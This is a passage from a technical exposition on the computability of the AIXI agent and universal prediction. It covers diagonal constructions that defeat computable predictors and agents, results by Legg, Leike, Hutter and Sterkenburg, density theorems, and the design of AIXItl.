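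1. In round k, run the first k programs for k steps each on the possible sequences of actions, and add up the weights of those that have printed the right percepts so far.
2. Use these weights to estimate the value of each action, looking k steps ahead.
3. Change the chosen action only if another one's estimate is higher by more than the margin.
4. Report the current choice and go on to round k + 1.

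If two actions are equally good, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, but the gap shrinks as the estimates converge. Eventually it stays within the margin, and the program stops switching between them. If one action is better than the current choice by more than the margin, the program eventually switches to a better one. There are finitely many actions, so the choice settles after finitely many changes.

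The margin has to be smaller than ε, because the agent may lose a little at every step and the losses add up. Under geometric discounting, any margin below ε(1 − γ) is safe. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, that bound is 0.0005. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, and the agent's value then converges to the optimum. They conclude in the 2015 paper that settling for ε-optimality is not very restrictive.

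Like any procedure of this kind, the program gives no signal that it has finished. In the prediction example, until the 6-bit program printed x, nothing distinguished it from a program that would never print anything. No general method can calculate how long to wait either, because a rule for how long each program might take to print x would solve the halting problem.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". An agent that must act by a deadline therefore has no guarantee that its current choice is within ε of the best. But with an estimable function, the user can set the precision in advance, such as ten decimal places for the circumference of a circle.

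No cleverer method can supply the missing guarantee on every universal machine. Leike and Hutter construct one on which any policy within 1/9 of AIXI's value would solve the halting problem. They combine an ordinary mixture ξ with an environment that imitates ξ until the agent has seen a row of ones followed by a zero. The length of the row picks out a program. One action then gives a reward of ½ forever, while the other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts and otherwise leads to the end of the environment. Because the special environment has four times the weight of ξ in the combination, the values of the two actions always differ by at least ⅛. An ε-optimal agent with ε = 1/9 must therefore choose the better action, and its choice reveals whether the program halts, so no such agent is computable on this machine. The proof that exact AIXI is incomputable works for every universal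 machine, but this stronger result is only known for specially chosen ones.

Later work has improved one part of the construction without changing its conclusion. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with non-negative rewards, a program can approach the value of a policy from below, which is a stronger property than limit computability. They note that this does not directly improve the result on ε-optimal agents, and that updating on evidence often destroys the property.

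### When the agent's lifetime is fixed

Hutter's 2012 survey described AIXI's actions as limit computable, which seems to conflict with the paper he and Leike published in 2015. The survey uses the simplest form of AIXI, with finitely many actions and percepts and a finite lifetime of m steps. A program can approximate every quantity in that formula more and more closely, and where one action is strictly best, the program's choice eventually settles on it. The 2015 paper also covers exact ties between two actions, which the survey passed over. Hutter's description is correct for the values and for an ε-optimal agent, but approximating the values doesn't by itself produce a procedure that settles on an exact best action for every m.

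For a fixed finite lifetime, though, AIXI is computable, which is a stronger property than being limit computable. Take an agent with two actions and two possible percepts that lives for ten steps. Each step can go in four ways, so the agent can face 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 different histories when it chooses an action. A policy is a table that gives one action for each history, and at one bit per entry the table fits into 44 kilobytes. There are finitely many such tables, and at least one of them is optimal in the universal mixture. A program that stores that table and looks up its actions is exactly AIXI for ten steps.

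Perhaps nobody can find the table, but a function is computable if some program produces it, even if no one can tell which program that is. In the same way, the answer to any single yes-or-no question is computable, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. To avoid this triviality, the 2015 paper treats finite-lifetime AIXI as one function that takes any lifetime m and returns the right policy for it. No finite table can cover all lifetimes, and the paper proves that this function is not computable.

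The proof fails for a single fixed lifetime because it needs a step t at which V*(hₜ) has fallen below w(μ), and the lifetime may end before that step. For the ten-step agent, the program for μ may have to contain the whole table, which could make w(μ) as small as about 2^(−349,525). Ten steps of zero reward are far too few to bring V*(hₜ) that low. The journal version excludes this case by requiring that the discount weights never run out. Geometric discounting meets this requirement because its weights shrink but never reach zero.

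The same condition limits the claim that every computable approximation of AIXI can be improved on. If an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts and a fixed lifetime of m steps, some program achieves the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so no other agent beats it on average. The argument for an endless series of better programs therefore requires agents with infinite lifetimes.

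## Constructing a task that defeats a given computable agent

The proof that no program computes AIXI relied on an environment that runs the agent's own program and rewards a different action from the one it outputs. The same method works against any program that predicts or acts, even one not designed to imitate AIXI. It is easiest to see with predictors, which only guess the next bit of a sequence.

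### Printing the opposite of every prediction

Let p be a program that reads a string of bits and always halts with a guess at the next one. A short loop generates a sequence that defeats it:

1. Run p on the bits printed so far, starting with the empty string.
2. Print the bit that p did not predict.
3. Go back to step 1.

In symbols, the sequence is xₜ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁…xₜ). It is computable because p always halts, and p predicts every bit of it wrong. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits. Given any such list, Cantor built a sequence missing from it by flipping the first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, and so on down the diagonal.

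Suppose p predicts whichever bit has occurred more often so far, and 0 if there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The defeating sequence is 101010…, which a trivial rule predicts perfectly by guessing 1 first and then always guessing the opposite of the last bit. But this alternation rule is no better in general. Running the same loop on it gives 000000…, which the majority rule predicts perfectly. The construction therefore proves that every predictor fails in some environment, but not that a predictor that succeeds there is better overall.

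If the predictor p gives probabilities, the loop prints the bit to which p gives the lower probability. A program may be unable to tell whether a probability is exactly ½, but a close estimate is enough. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, p never gives the printed bit a probability above 0.51. Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that p then does no better than random guessing.

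### Putnam's conditions and Solomonoff's way round them

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal construction against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted a function that measures how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, for example how strongly the two-winged ravens seen so far support the claim that the next one has two wings. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) recounts two conditions that Putnam set for such a function. First, it should detect every computable pattern, meaning that its confidence in the next case approaches 1 as confirming cases accumulate. Second, because it would otherwise be "of no use to anybody", in Putnam's words, one must be able to compute at any stage how many further confirming cases in a row would make it give the next case more than an even chance.

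No function meets both conditions. Suppose a sequence consists of 1s until the function gives another 1 a probability above ½, then has a 0, and then repeats the process. The second condition makes this sequence computable, yet the function gives every 0 in it a probability below ½, so the probability it gives the correct next symbol never approaches 1. Carnap's functions of the time also had a more obvious limitation. They depended on how often each outcome had occurred but not on the order, so they could not have learned 101010… either.

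Putnam described his result in a radio talk as an argument against the existence of a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He preferred the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method eventually adopts it. But if a program makes the proposals, the whole method is a program, and the diagonal construction yields a computable sequence that no proposed hypothesis describes. Carnap replied that his system was provisional and covered only simple languages, and that a later inductive logic might deal with scientific theories. He had also conceded that degrees of confirmation are not computable in general.

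In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid made a similar point about forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Legg reports Dawid's observation that every statistical forecasting system is uncalibrated on some sequences. The diagonal construction produces such a sequence by making it rain on every day when the forecast chance of rain is 50 per cent or less, and on no other day.

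In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) reads Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to meet both of Putnam's conditions and argues that it fails. He starts from a mixture of all computable predictors and measures performance by logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred has a loss of −log₂ q, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 1 for an even chance. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that predictor's starting weight. With a weight of 1/1000, the excess is at most 10, however long the sequence runs.

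This mixture is universal, but no program can compute it. If one could, the diagonal construction would give a computable sequence on which the mixture loses about 1 at every step, so its total loss would grow without limit. But some predictor in the mixture gets that sequence exactly right, which would keep the mixture's total loss below a fixed bound, so we have a contradiction.

Solomonoff and, more rigorously, Leonid Levin avoided this problem by admitting programs that may stop producing output. The diagonal construction needs a program's output before it can reverse it, so it waits forever if the output never comes. The enlarged class contains its own universal mixture. But this solution only works for the probabilities of whole strings. Predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and no program can approach the ratios from below. Sterkenburg's proof, mentioned above, uses another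 diagonal construction, which prints 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 passes ½, then prints a 0, and repeats. The estimate must pass ½ each time, because a universal predictor learns any sequence that continues with 1s forever. The result is a computable sequence on which the predictor never settles. Allowing predictors that are only limit computable doesn't help, since the original argument also applies to machines with a halting oracle.

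If a program decides when to stop refining a limit-computable prediction and act on it, the whole procedure is computable, and some sequence defeats it. If no program can make that decision, no computer can follow the method. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learning method needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that suit some data and not others. He thinks researchers would do better to examine those assumptions than to pursue universality. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see no hope for an implementable algorithm that learns all computable data. Neither conclusion rules out a program that learns a very large part of that data.

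### How complex a powerful predictor has to be

Legg asks how large that part can be. By his generous standard, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. The predictor may use any amount of time and memory, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last mistake.

By this standard, every computable sequence has a predictor about as simple as the sequence itself. The predictor counts the bits it has seen, runs the program that generates the sequence, and reports the next bit. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even one that begins with a million random bits. This raises the question of whether a single short predictor could learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

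The diagonal construction rules this out. The program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and the fixed loop that reverses its answers. If x is the infinite sequence that defeats p, the complexities of the two satisfy

K(x) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the cost of the loop and does not depend on p. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn x, so K(x) must be greater than n, and therefore

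K(p) > n − c

If the loop takes 50 bits, a predictor that learns to predict every sequence with complexity up to 1,000 bits must be longer than 950 bits. The argument hardly depends on how one measures complexity. Legg notes that it also works for measures that include running time, as long as reversing a bit adds little to the complexity.

A predictor of roughly that length does exist. It runs all programs of up to n bits and copies one whose output matches the data. Some of these programs stop printing, and the predictor cannot compute which ones, so Legg builds in a number, h, which is how many of them print forever. After k bits of data, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts with one that matches the data. At least h programs always print that many bits, so the predictor always halts. For large enough k, only the programs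 that print forever reach k + 1 bits. They produce finitely many different sequences, and eventually only the correct one still matches the data.

Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. Learning every sequence of complexity up to n therefore takes a predictor of about n bits, to within a logarithmic term. Most of those bits are information about which programs run forever, which the predictor cannot learn from the data. No program can calculate h from n either. If one could, the predictor would only need to contain n, which takes about log₂ n bits, contradicting the lower bound.

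Legg also proves that there is a single sequence, with a complexity of only about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. The previous bound leaves this open because it applies to a predictor that has to learn a whole collection of sequences, each of which might be easy for some short predictor. For the proof, Legg constructs a predictor that runs all predictors shorter than n bits and follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. (He builds in the number of these predictors so that the search for them can stop once it has found them all.) On the sequence that defeats this combined predictor, the current leader is wrong at every step, so the number of mistakes grows without limit for every short predictor.

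### Predictors whose power no one can prove

Powerful predictors exist, but beyond some level of complexity, no formal system can prove how powerful a given predictor is. Legg proves this by adapting an argument Gregory Chaitin used to derive a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Given a formal system and a number n, a program can go through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof that a particular predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It then prints p and stops. The program contains a description of the formal system (its axioms and rules of inference), the code for the search, and n. The first two have a fixed length, and in Legg's encoding n = 2,000 takes at most 19 bits.

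If the search succeeded, this short program would describe p, so K(p) would be little more than the length of the formal system's description. But a predictor with the proven ability has K(p) > n − c, which contradicts this for large n. The search therefore never succeeds, so the system contains no such proof for any predictor. Legg estimates that with reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, the limit is around n = 1,000. He states the theorem for consistent systems, but the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that whatever the system proves about predictors is true.

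Legg infers that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. An engineer could have a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 and never be able to prove it. But the theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor learns every sequence up to such a complexity. One can still prove that a predictor learns some other very large class of sequences, and Legg does so himself.

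### The cost of generating a hard sequence

The class consists of sequences that a program can generate within a time limit. The limit is extremely loose: from some point on, the program must print the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, counted from its start. One fixed, short predictor learns every such sequence. Given n bits of data, it works as follows:

1. Run every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
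2. Keep the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and whose first n bits match the data.
3. List them in a fixed order, with shorter programs first, and predict the next bit of the first one on the list. If the list is empty, predict 1.

Let q be a program that generates the sequence within the time limit. Once n is large enough, q is always on the list. After that, only a program ahead of q can cause a wrong prediction, and that program is then permanently eliminated because its output no longer matches the data. Only finitely many programs are ahead of q, so the mistakes eventually stop. There may be many mistakes, since about two million programs may come before q if it is 20 bits long. But the predictor's code is the same length for every sequence. Legg adds that the proof still works if a faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, replaces 2ⁿ.

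It follows that any sequence that requires a complex predictor takes an extremely long time to generate. Any program that prints it must take at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit, for infinitely many values of n. If n = 100 is one of these values, the program needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine running at 10¹⁸ steps per second about 40,000 years. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. So although the lower bound of about n bits is correct, it comes from sequences that nobody is likely to encounter.

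The diagonal construction still applies to the short predictor. The program for its defeating sequence is also short, but it has to run the predictor for each new bit, which means running up to about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. The total of up to about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps is far beyond the time limit of 2ⁿ, so the predictor never learns to recognise the sequence.

Practical predictors lack this protection because they are fast. A program can generate each bit of the defeating sequence by running the predictor once and flipping its prediction, so a fast predictor has a defeating sequence that is also fast to generate. For the majority rule, this takes almost no computation. The short predictor is safe from quickly generated sequences only because it runs for far longer than the programs that generate them. A similar question of which agent has enough computing time to simulate the other arises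 when two agents try to predict each other. Legg notes that limiting the generator's time but not the predictor's makes the problem trivial. He suggests that a realistic theory would have to limit both and also consider how fast the predictor learns, which he expects to be much harder to analyse.

### From predictors to agents

An agent has to predict the rewards that its actions will bring, so Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, argues that the limits on predictors carry over to agents. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, apply the diagonal construction to agents directly. Given a computable policy π, they define an environment μ that runs π on the history so far and rewards any other action:

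rₜ = 1 if aₜ ≠ π(hₜ), and 0 otherwise

Take an agent with two buttons, A and B, that presses A first, repeats an action that earned a reward, and switches after earning nothing. In μ, it presses A and gets 0, then switches to B, which no longer earns a reward. It keeps alternating and never earns anything. An agent that presses B, A, B, A and so on, regardless of what happens, earns 1 at every step. After each success, the agent inside μ would repeat the last action, so pressing the other button earns the reward.

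In μ, an agent has to depart from π at every step to keep receiving reward, whereas the environment in the proof about AIXI gave reward forever after a single departure. π has value 0 in μ and the best attainable value is 1, the largest possible gap. As in that proof, the effect on the Legg-Hutter score may still be tiny, because μ may have very little weight.

Lattimore and Hutter use this environment to show that no computable agent eventually learns to act optimally everywhere. At each step t, let dₜ be the gap between the best attainable value in μ and the value of continuing with π, both measured from the history that π has produced so far. They define two standards for a class of environments:

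- π is strongly asymptotically optimal if dₜ tends to 0 in every environment of the class.
- π is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap, (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n, tends to 0 in every environment of the class.

The weak standard allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare. An agent that wastes steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will have wasted only 20 of its first million steps. It can meet the weak standard, but under geometric discounting it fails the strong one because the gap keeps reappearing. Under both standards, an agent that has fallen into a trap, a state where no policy can earn anything, counts as optimal because the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for agents that have to learn in environments with irreversible mistakes.

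Their class contains all deterministic computable environments, so if π is computable, the class includes the environment that rewards every departure from π. In that environment the gap is 1 at every step, so the average gap is also 1. π therefore fails the weak standard, and so also the strong one.

If the discount weights are computable, as all the familiar kinds are, no agent meets the strong standard, whether or not the agent itself is computable. The proof uses an environment in which the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, because each stretch would push its value well below ½. With γ = 0.99, there is some step T after which it never chooses "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is the same, except that after step T the 29th consecutive "down", and every "down" after that, gives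 a reward of 1. The agent never reaches the 29th "down", so it receives the same rewards in both environments. In the second one its value is at most 0.5 from step T on, whereas always choosing "down" would be worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. An agent would have to keep exploring to avoid missing such opportunities, but this exploration keeps lowering its reward in environments where there is nothing to find.

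Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak standard. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step k, it has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions about log k steps long. The bursts take up fewer than 200 of the first million steps, and they become rare enough that the average reward lost to them tends to zero. They also grow long enough to eventually try any fixed sequence of actions. But this agent is not computable, partly because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

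Some agents that look further ahead as they age cannot meet even the weak standard. With discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight that remains at step t lies beyond step 2t. A worthwhile reward can therefore require exploring from step t to step 2t. An agent that keeps exploring this way spends a substantial share of its time doing so, and its average gap doesn't vanish in environments without such a reward.

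Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a computable agent with access to random numbers could meet the weak standard, though they think it unlikely. Legg's treatment of probabilistic predictors suggests why. If a program can calculate the agent's action probabilities after every history, an environment with two actions can reward only the action the agent is less likely to take, so the agent earns at most about half of the available reward.

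AIXI fails the weak standard too, so failing these standards doesn't set computable agents apart from it. Orseau proved that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that the result about computable agents matters much in practice, because the environment that defeats a program is about as complex as the program itself and the world does not generally seem to be adversarial. For smaller classes of environments, such as Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards, their exploring agent needs only a computer and a source of random numbers.

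## Constructing a better computable agent from a given one

For every computable agent with an infinite lifetime, there is another computable agent with a higher Legg-Hutter score under the same universal mixture. Finding an environment where the first agent fails would not prove this, because every program fails in some environment and another may not do better on average. The proof instead relies on the facts that no computable agent reaches the top score and that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. Each computable agent therefore falls short of the top score by some amount, and some other computable agent falls short by less.

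### No program reaches the top score

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* derives the first fact from the incomputability of AIXI, but that incomputability does not by itself show that no program can get the top score. AIXI acts optimally after every history, but the score is the agent's value at the start, so histories that never arise while the agent is acting do not affect it. An agent other than AIXI could therefore get the top score and still act foolishly after those histories.

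Leike and Hutter's proof for AIXI also covers this case. It uses only the histories that the agent π produces in the environment μ, where the reward is 0 until an action differs from π's and 1 from then on. The mixture gives μ positive weight, so it also gives each of these histories positive probability. If π acted suboptimally after one of them, a better continuation from that point would raise its score. An agent with the top score must therefore act optimally after all of them, which is enough for the contradiction.

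Computable agents that randomise cannot achieve the top score either. If one did, then after any history that could arise, every action it took with positive probability would have to be a best action. A program could estimate the probabilities until one was clearly above zero, then take that action. That program would be a deterministic agent with the top score, which cannot exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) reaches the related conclusion that, under a broad family of intelligence measures, agents gain nothing from a genuine random number generator.

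### Memorising AIXI's first actions

The second fact follows from discounting. Suppose two agents act identically for the first k steps, whatever percepts they receive. Their expected rewards over those steps are equal, so their scores can differ by at most the share of the discount weight that lies beyond step k:

|Υ(π₁) − Υ(π₂)| ≤ (γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Under geometric discounting, the right-hand side is γᵏ.

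An agent can look up AIXI's action in a table for the first k steps and then repeat one arbitrary action forever. This agent is computable because the table is finite, and its score is within γᵏ of AIXI's. If γ = 0.9, a table for 44 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097.

To beat a given computable agent π:

1. Let g be the gap between AIXI's score and π's. It is positive because π does not reach the top score.
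2. Choose k large enough that γᵏ is smaller than g.
3. Store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table. The table agent scores at least Υ(AIXI) − γᵏ, which is more than Υ(AIXI) − g, the score of π.

If AIXI scored 0.60 and π scored 0.59, the table agent for 44 steps would score at least 0.5903. This agent is also computable, so an agent with a longer table beats it, and so on without end.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* states the result more generally, as a density theorem. For any policy and any margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of it. The proof uses the same kind of table. The theorem also applies to the policy that minimises expected reward. No program can match that policy either, so for any program there is always a worse one as well as a better one.

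The tables are far too large to build. A table needs one action for each sequence of percepts the agent may have received, since the table already determines the agent's past actions. With four possible percepts, 44 steps require 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁴³ entries, or about 10²⁶. At one bit per entry, the table would fill about 13 trillion terabytes. Reducing the margin by a factor of ten requires about 22 more steps and makes the table more than ten trillion times larger. At γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.01 requires 459 steps and nearly 10²⁷⁶ entries.

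From step 45 on, the table agent ignores everything it observes. It may then earn nothing in an environment where AIXI would earn the maximum, but this lowers its score by less than 0.01 because so little discount weight remains. This also explains why the density theorem is consistent with Leike and Hutter's result that, on some universal machines, no program stays within 1/9 of AIXI's value after every history. Their result includes late and improbable histories, which contribute little to a score measured from the start.

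### Changing a single action

The table agent discards π, including whatever it does well. A much smaller change to π also raises the score, and it comes from the same environment μ that Leike and Hutter use against AIXI.

When π acts in μ, it earns a reward of 0 at every step. Let pₜ be the probability that the mixture gives to the first t − 1 percepts π receives in μ. As t grows, pₜ never rises, and it never falls below w(μ) because μ gives these percepts probability 1. It therefore approaches a limit p ≥ w(μ).

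After t − 1 rewards of 0, the mixture assigns probability p/pₜ to π earning 0 forever. The value of continuing with π is therefore at most 1 − p/pₜ, which shrinks towards zero. As in the proof about AIXI, the value of a different action is at least w(μ)/pₜ, the current weight of μ, so the different action is eventually worth more. The agent needs to take it only once, because μ keeps giving rewards even if the agent returns to π at the next step.

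So the better agent can be π with a single exception: after one particular history, it takes a different action. Under geometric discounting, its score exceeds π's by at least

γᵗ⁻¹ · (w(μ) − (pₜ − p))

which is positive as soon as pₜ is within w(μ) of its limit. Suppose γ = 0.9, w(μ) = 0.001, and at step 50 pₜ is still 0.0002 above p. Changing the action at step 50 then raises the score by at least 0.0000046. The changed agent is also a program, so it has an environment of its own that rewards a departure from it, and a second exception improves it again.

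### Why no program can find the better agent in general

As with a fixed lifetime, the correct table exists for every k, but no single program can produce all of these tables, because such a program would compute AIXI. Repairing an agent with a single exception has a similar problem. To find the right step, a program would have to know how close pₜ is to its limit, but it can approximate pₜ only from below, and the limit depends on infinitely many future percepts.

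The gap g is also unknown. A program can approximate π's score and AIXI's from below, but the difference between the estimates may grow or shrink at any time. Even an engineer who had AIXI's tables for every length could not in general tell which was long enough to beat π. Comparing two given computable agents is easier, because the comparison is limit computable whenever their scores differ.

A mechanical improver cannot succeed with every agent either, if it always has to deliver a working one. Suppose a program takes the code of any program as input and always returns the code of an agent that halts with an action. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, some program behaves exactly like the version that the improver makes of it. That program is then a working agent, and the improver has returned an agent with the same behaviour and the same score.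 (The argument does not cover an improver that may return a broken agent when its input is broken.)

### How much there is to gain

No agent can improve on π by more than the gap between π's score and AIXI's, and the same limit applies to the total gain from a series of improvements. If AIXI scores 0.60 and π scores 0.59, even an infinite series of successively better agents can add at most 0.01 in total.

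The series also need not come close to the top. This is easy to see using a way of combining agents that Alexander and colleagues define. The combined agent behaves as if a lottery at the start had picked one of several agents to act for the whole interaction. Its expected reward in any environment is therefore the weighted average of the individual agents' expected rewards there. A policy in the formal sense has no memory to store the lottery's result, but the history includes its past actions, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is to be acting as each agent. If one agent always goes left and the other always goes right, an even mixture of the two picks left or right at random on the first step and repeats that choice forever.

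Alexander and colleagues prove that the score of such a mixture is the weighted average of its members' scores. Suppose agent A scores 0.50 and agent B scores 0.60. A mixture that gives B a weight of 0.005 scores 0.5005, and raising the weight to 0.0075 and then 0.00875 gives scores of 0.50075 and 0.500875. If each further step adds half as much weight as the one before, every agent in the series beats its predecessor, but none reaches 0.501, while B, which was available from the start, scores 0.60.

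How much each step improves the agent also depends on the universal mixture. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a mixture that gives one environment a weight of more than 0.999. In that environment, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, so a deterministic agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. In a series of ever better deterministic agents, at most one step can be large, and all the others together add less than 0.002. For any computable agent and any positive margin, there is also a universal mixture under which the agent's score is within that margin of AIXI's.

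*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's Legg-Hutter score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Doing better in one of the more complex environments does add less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, to the score. But there are so many of them that together they may have a noticeable share of the weight, so the objection is stronger for a gain in one complex environment than for gains across many.

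*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that because AIXI's score is an upper bound, self-improving machines can raise their scores only by a bounded amount, and the real increase in their intelligence may be bounded too. The essay compares this with chess, where a perfect strategy exists but requires an infeasible amount of computation. Suppose a chess program's strength at time t is t, on a scale where perfect play is 1. Its strength approaches 1 without any explosion. If strength is measured as 1/(1 − t), the same program's strength goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The essay argues that the first scale is more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only slightly better than one at t.

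The essay also considers the opposite possibility, that among agents all close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which one survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a race. It calls the sporting analogy weak, and a higher average score does not imply winning such a contest.

### Agents that consider only short programs

An engineer cannot compute AIXI's actions, but might hope to approach AIXI by letting an agent consider more and more programs. The n-bit agent considers only environments with programs of up to n bits, rescales their weights to add up to 1, and acts optimally for that smaller mixture. In the example with three environments, increasing n works for some lifetimes but not others.

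The 2-bit agent considers only the first environment, where B never pays, so it always takes A. The 3-bit agent also considers the second environment, where B pays 1 every time, and gives the two environments weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Under these weights, trying B first earns an average of 2m/3 − 1/3 over a lifetime of m steps, compared with m/2 for always taking A, so the agent tries B in any lifetime longer than two steps. The 4-bit agent considers all three environments, so it is the AIXI of the earlier example and tries B only in lifetimes longer than four steps.

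| Agent | Plan at m = 3 | Average at m = 3 | Plan at m = 10 | Average at m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | Always A | 1.50 | Always A | 5.00 |
| 3-bit | B first | 1.43 | B first | 5.43 |
| 4-bit | Always A | 1.50 | B first | 5.43 |

The averages use the full weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. At m = 10, the 3-bit and 4-bit agents follow the same plan, so the 4-bit agent gains nothing from considering the extra program. Both average 5.43, compared with 5 for the 2-bit agent, although they earn less than it does in the first environment (4.5 to 5) and the third (0 to 5).

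At m = 3, the 3-bit agent also loses on average. It expects a reward of 1.67 from trying B first but averages only 1.43, while the 2-bit agent gets 1.50 by never trying B. The added program describes an environment where trying B is worthwhile, but the program for the environment where B is a trap is one bit too long to be included. If the agent falls into the trap, B yields 0 and then A yields 0 as well, which is impossible in both environments that it considers. Bayes' rule then has no nonzero weights left to update, but this doesn't affect the agent's reward, because by then every action yields 0.

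Genewein and colleagues suggest that, given the right algorithms, more computation and data improve the score in principle. In the example, extending the search from 2 bits to 3 lowers the score at m = 3, so more computation does not automatically raise the score, even when the agent plans perfectly with the programs it considers.

Considering more programs does improve the guarantee on the score. The n-bit agent falls short of AIXI's score, the maximum, by at most the total weight of the environments it leaves out. No agent has a higher weighted total on the environments the n-bit agent considers, so AIXI can be ahead only on the others, by at most 1 in each. In the example, the 2-bit agent leaves out 3/7 of the weight and the 3-bit agent 1/7, so the largest possible shortfall drops from 0.43 to 0.14. But at m = 3, the actual shortfall rises from 0 to about 0.02 on the same scale from 0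 to 1.

In the full class of computable environments, the weight left out tends to zero as n grows. The scores of the n-bit agents therefore approach the maximum, though increasing n may sometimes lower the score. No program can calculate how fast the weight left out shrinks, so there is no general way to work out how large n must be to come within a given margin of the maximum.

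## Building and testing approximations within a computing budget

A long enough table of AIXI's first actions beats any given program on average, but no general method can fill in the table. Engineers need an agent whose code they can write down and whose running time they know. Hutter designed such an agent, AIXItl, and proved that it is, in one sense, optimal among agents of limited size and speed. It is far too slow to use, so the approximations that researchers have run consider far fewer environments and sample only some of the possible futures.

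### AIXItl, a contest between short programs

The simplest way to limit AIXI is to shrink its mixture to environments whose programs have at most l bits and need at most t computing steps per cycle of action and percept. Hutter calculates that an agent which plans h cycles ahead by full search would then need time of the order of

(number of actions × number of percepts)ʰ · 2ˡ · t

per cycle. In chess, such an agent would do better than any player that searches every line of play in time t, but it would take about 2ˡ times as long. Hutter considers this useless even without the factor of 2ˡ, because a player that searches every line in a reasonable time is a very poor one.

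AIXItl therefore searches over agents instead of environments. It runs every program of at most l bits as a candidate, whatever method the program uses inside, and follows the best one. The obvious measure of "best" is the candidate's expected reward in the universal mixture, but no program can compute that. So in each cycle a candidate p has to output an action together with a number w, its claim about the expected reward if it stays in charge. To prevent boasting, AIXItl admits only candidates with a proof that the claim is never too high:

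w(h) ≤ V(p, ξ | h) for every history h

Hutter leaves out the division by the probability of the history, which is the same for all candidates. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Go through all strings of a fixed length, l_P bits, and pick out those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value. Keep these programs.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run the remaining programs on the history for up to t computing steps each. If a program has not answered by then, stop it and count its claim as 0.
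4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

The first two steps happen only once, before the agent acts. Some candidate programs are certain to pass the test. For example, a program can approximate AIXI's value from below, stop after a fixed time, and report the value reached so far along with the matching action. With more time, the reported value can get closer to the optimum. A program with no justified value to report can report 0, which is never an overestimate because rewards are never negative.

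Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program p that has at most l bits, needs at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it never overestimates its own value. "Effectively" here means that after every history, the value estimate AIXItl acts on is at least as high as p's. This holds because AIXItl picks the highest estimate from a set that includes p's.

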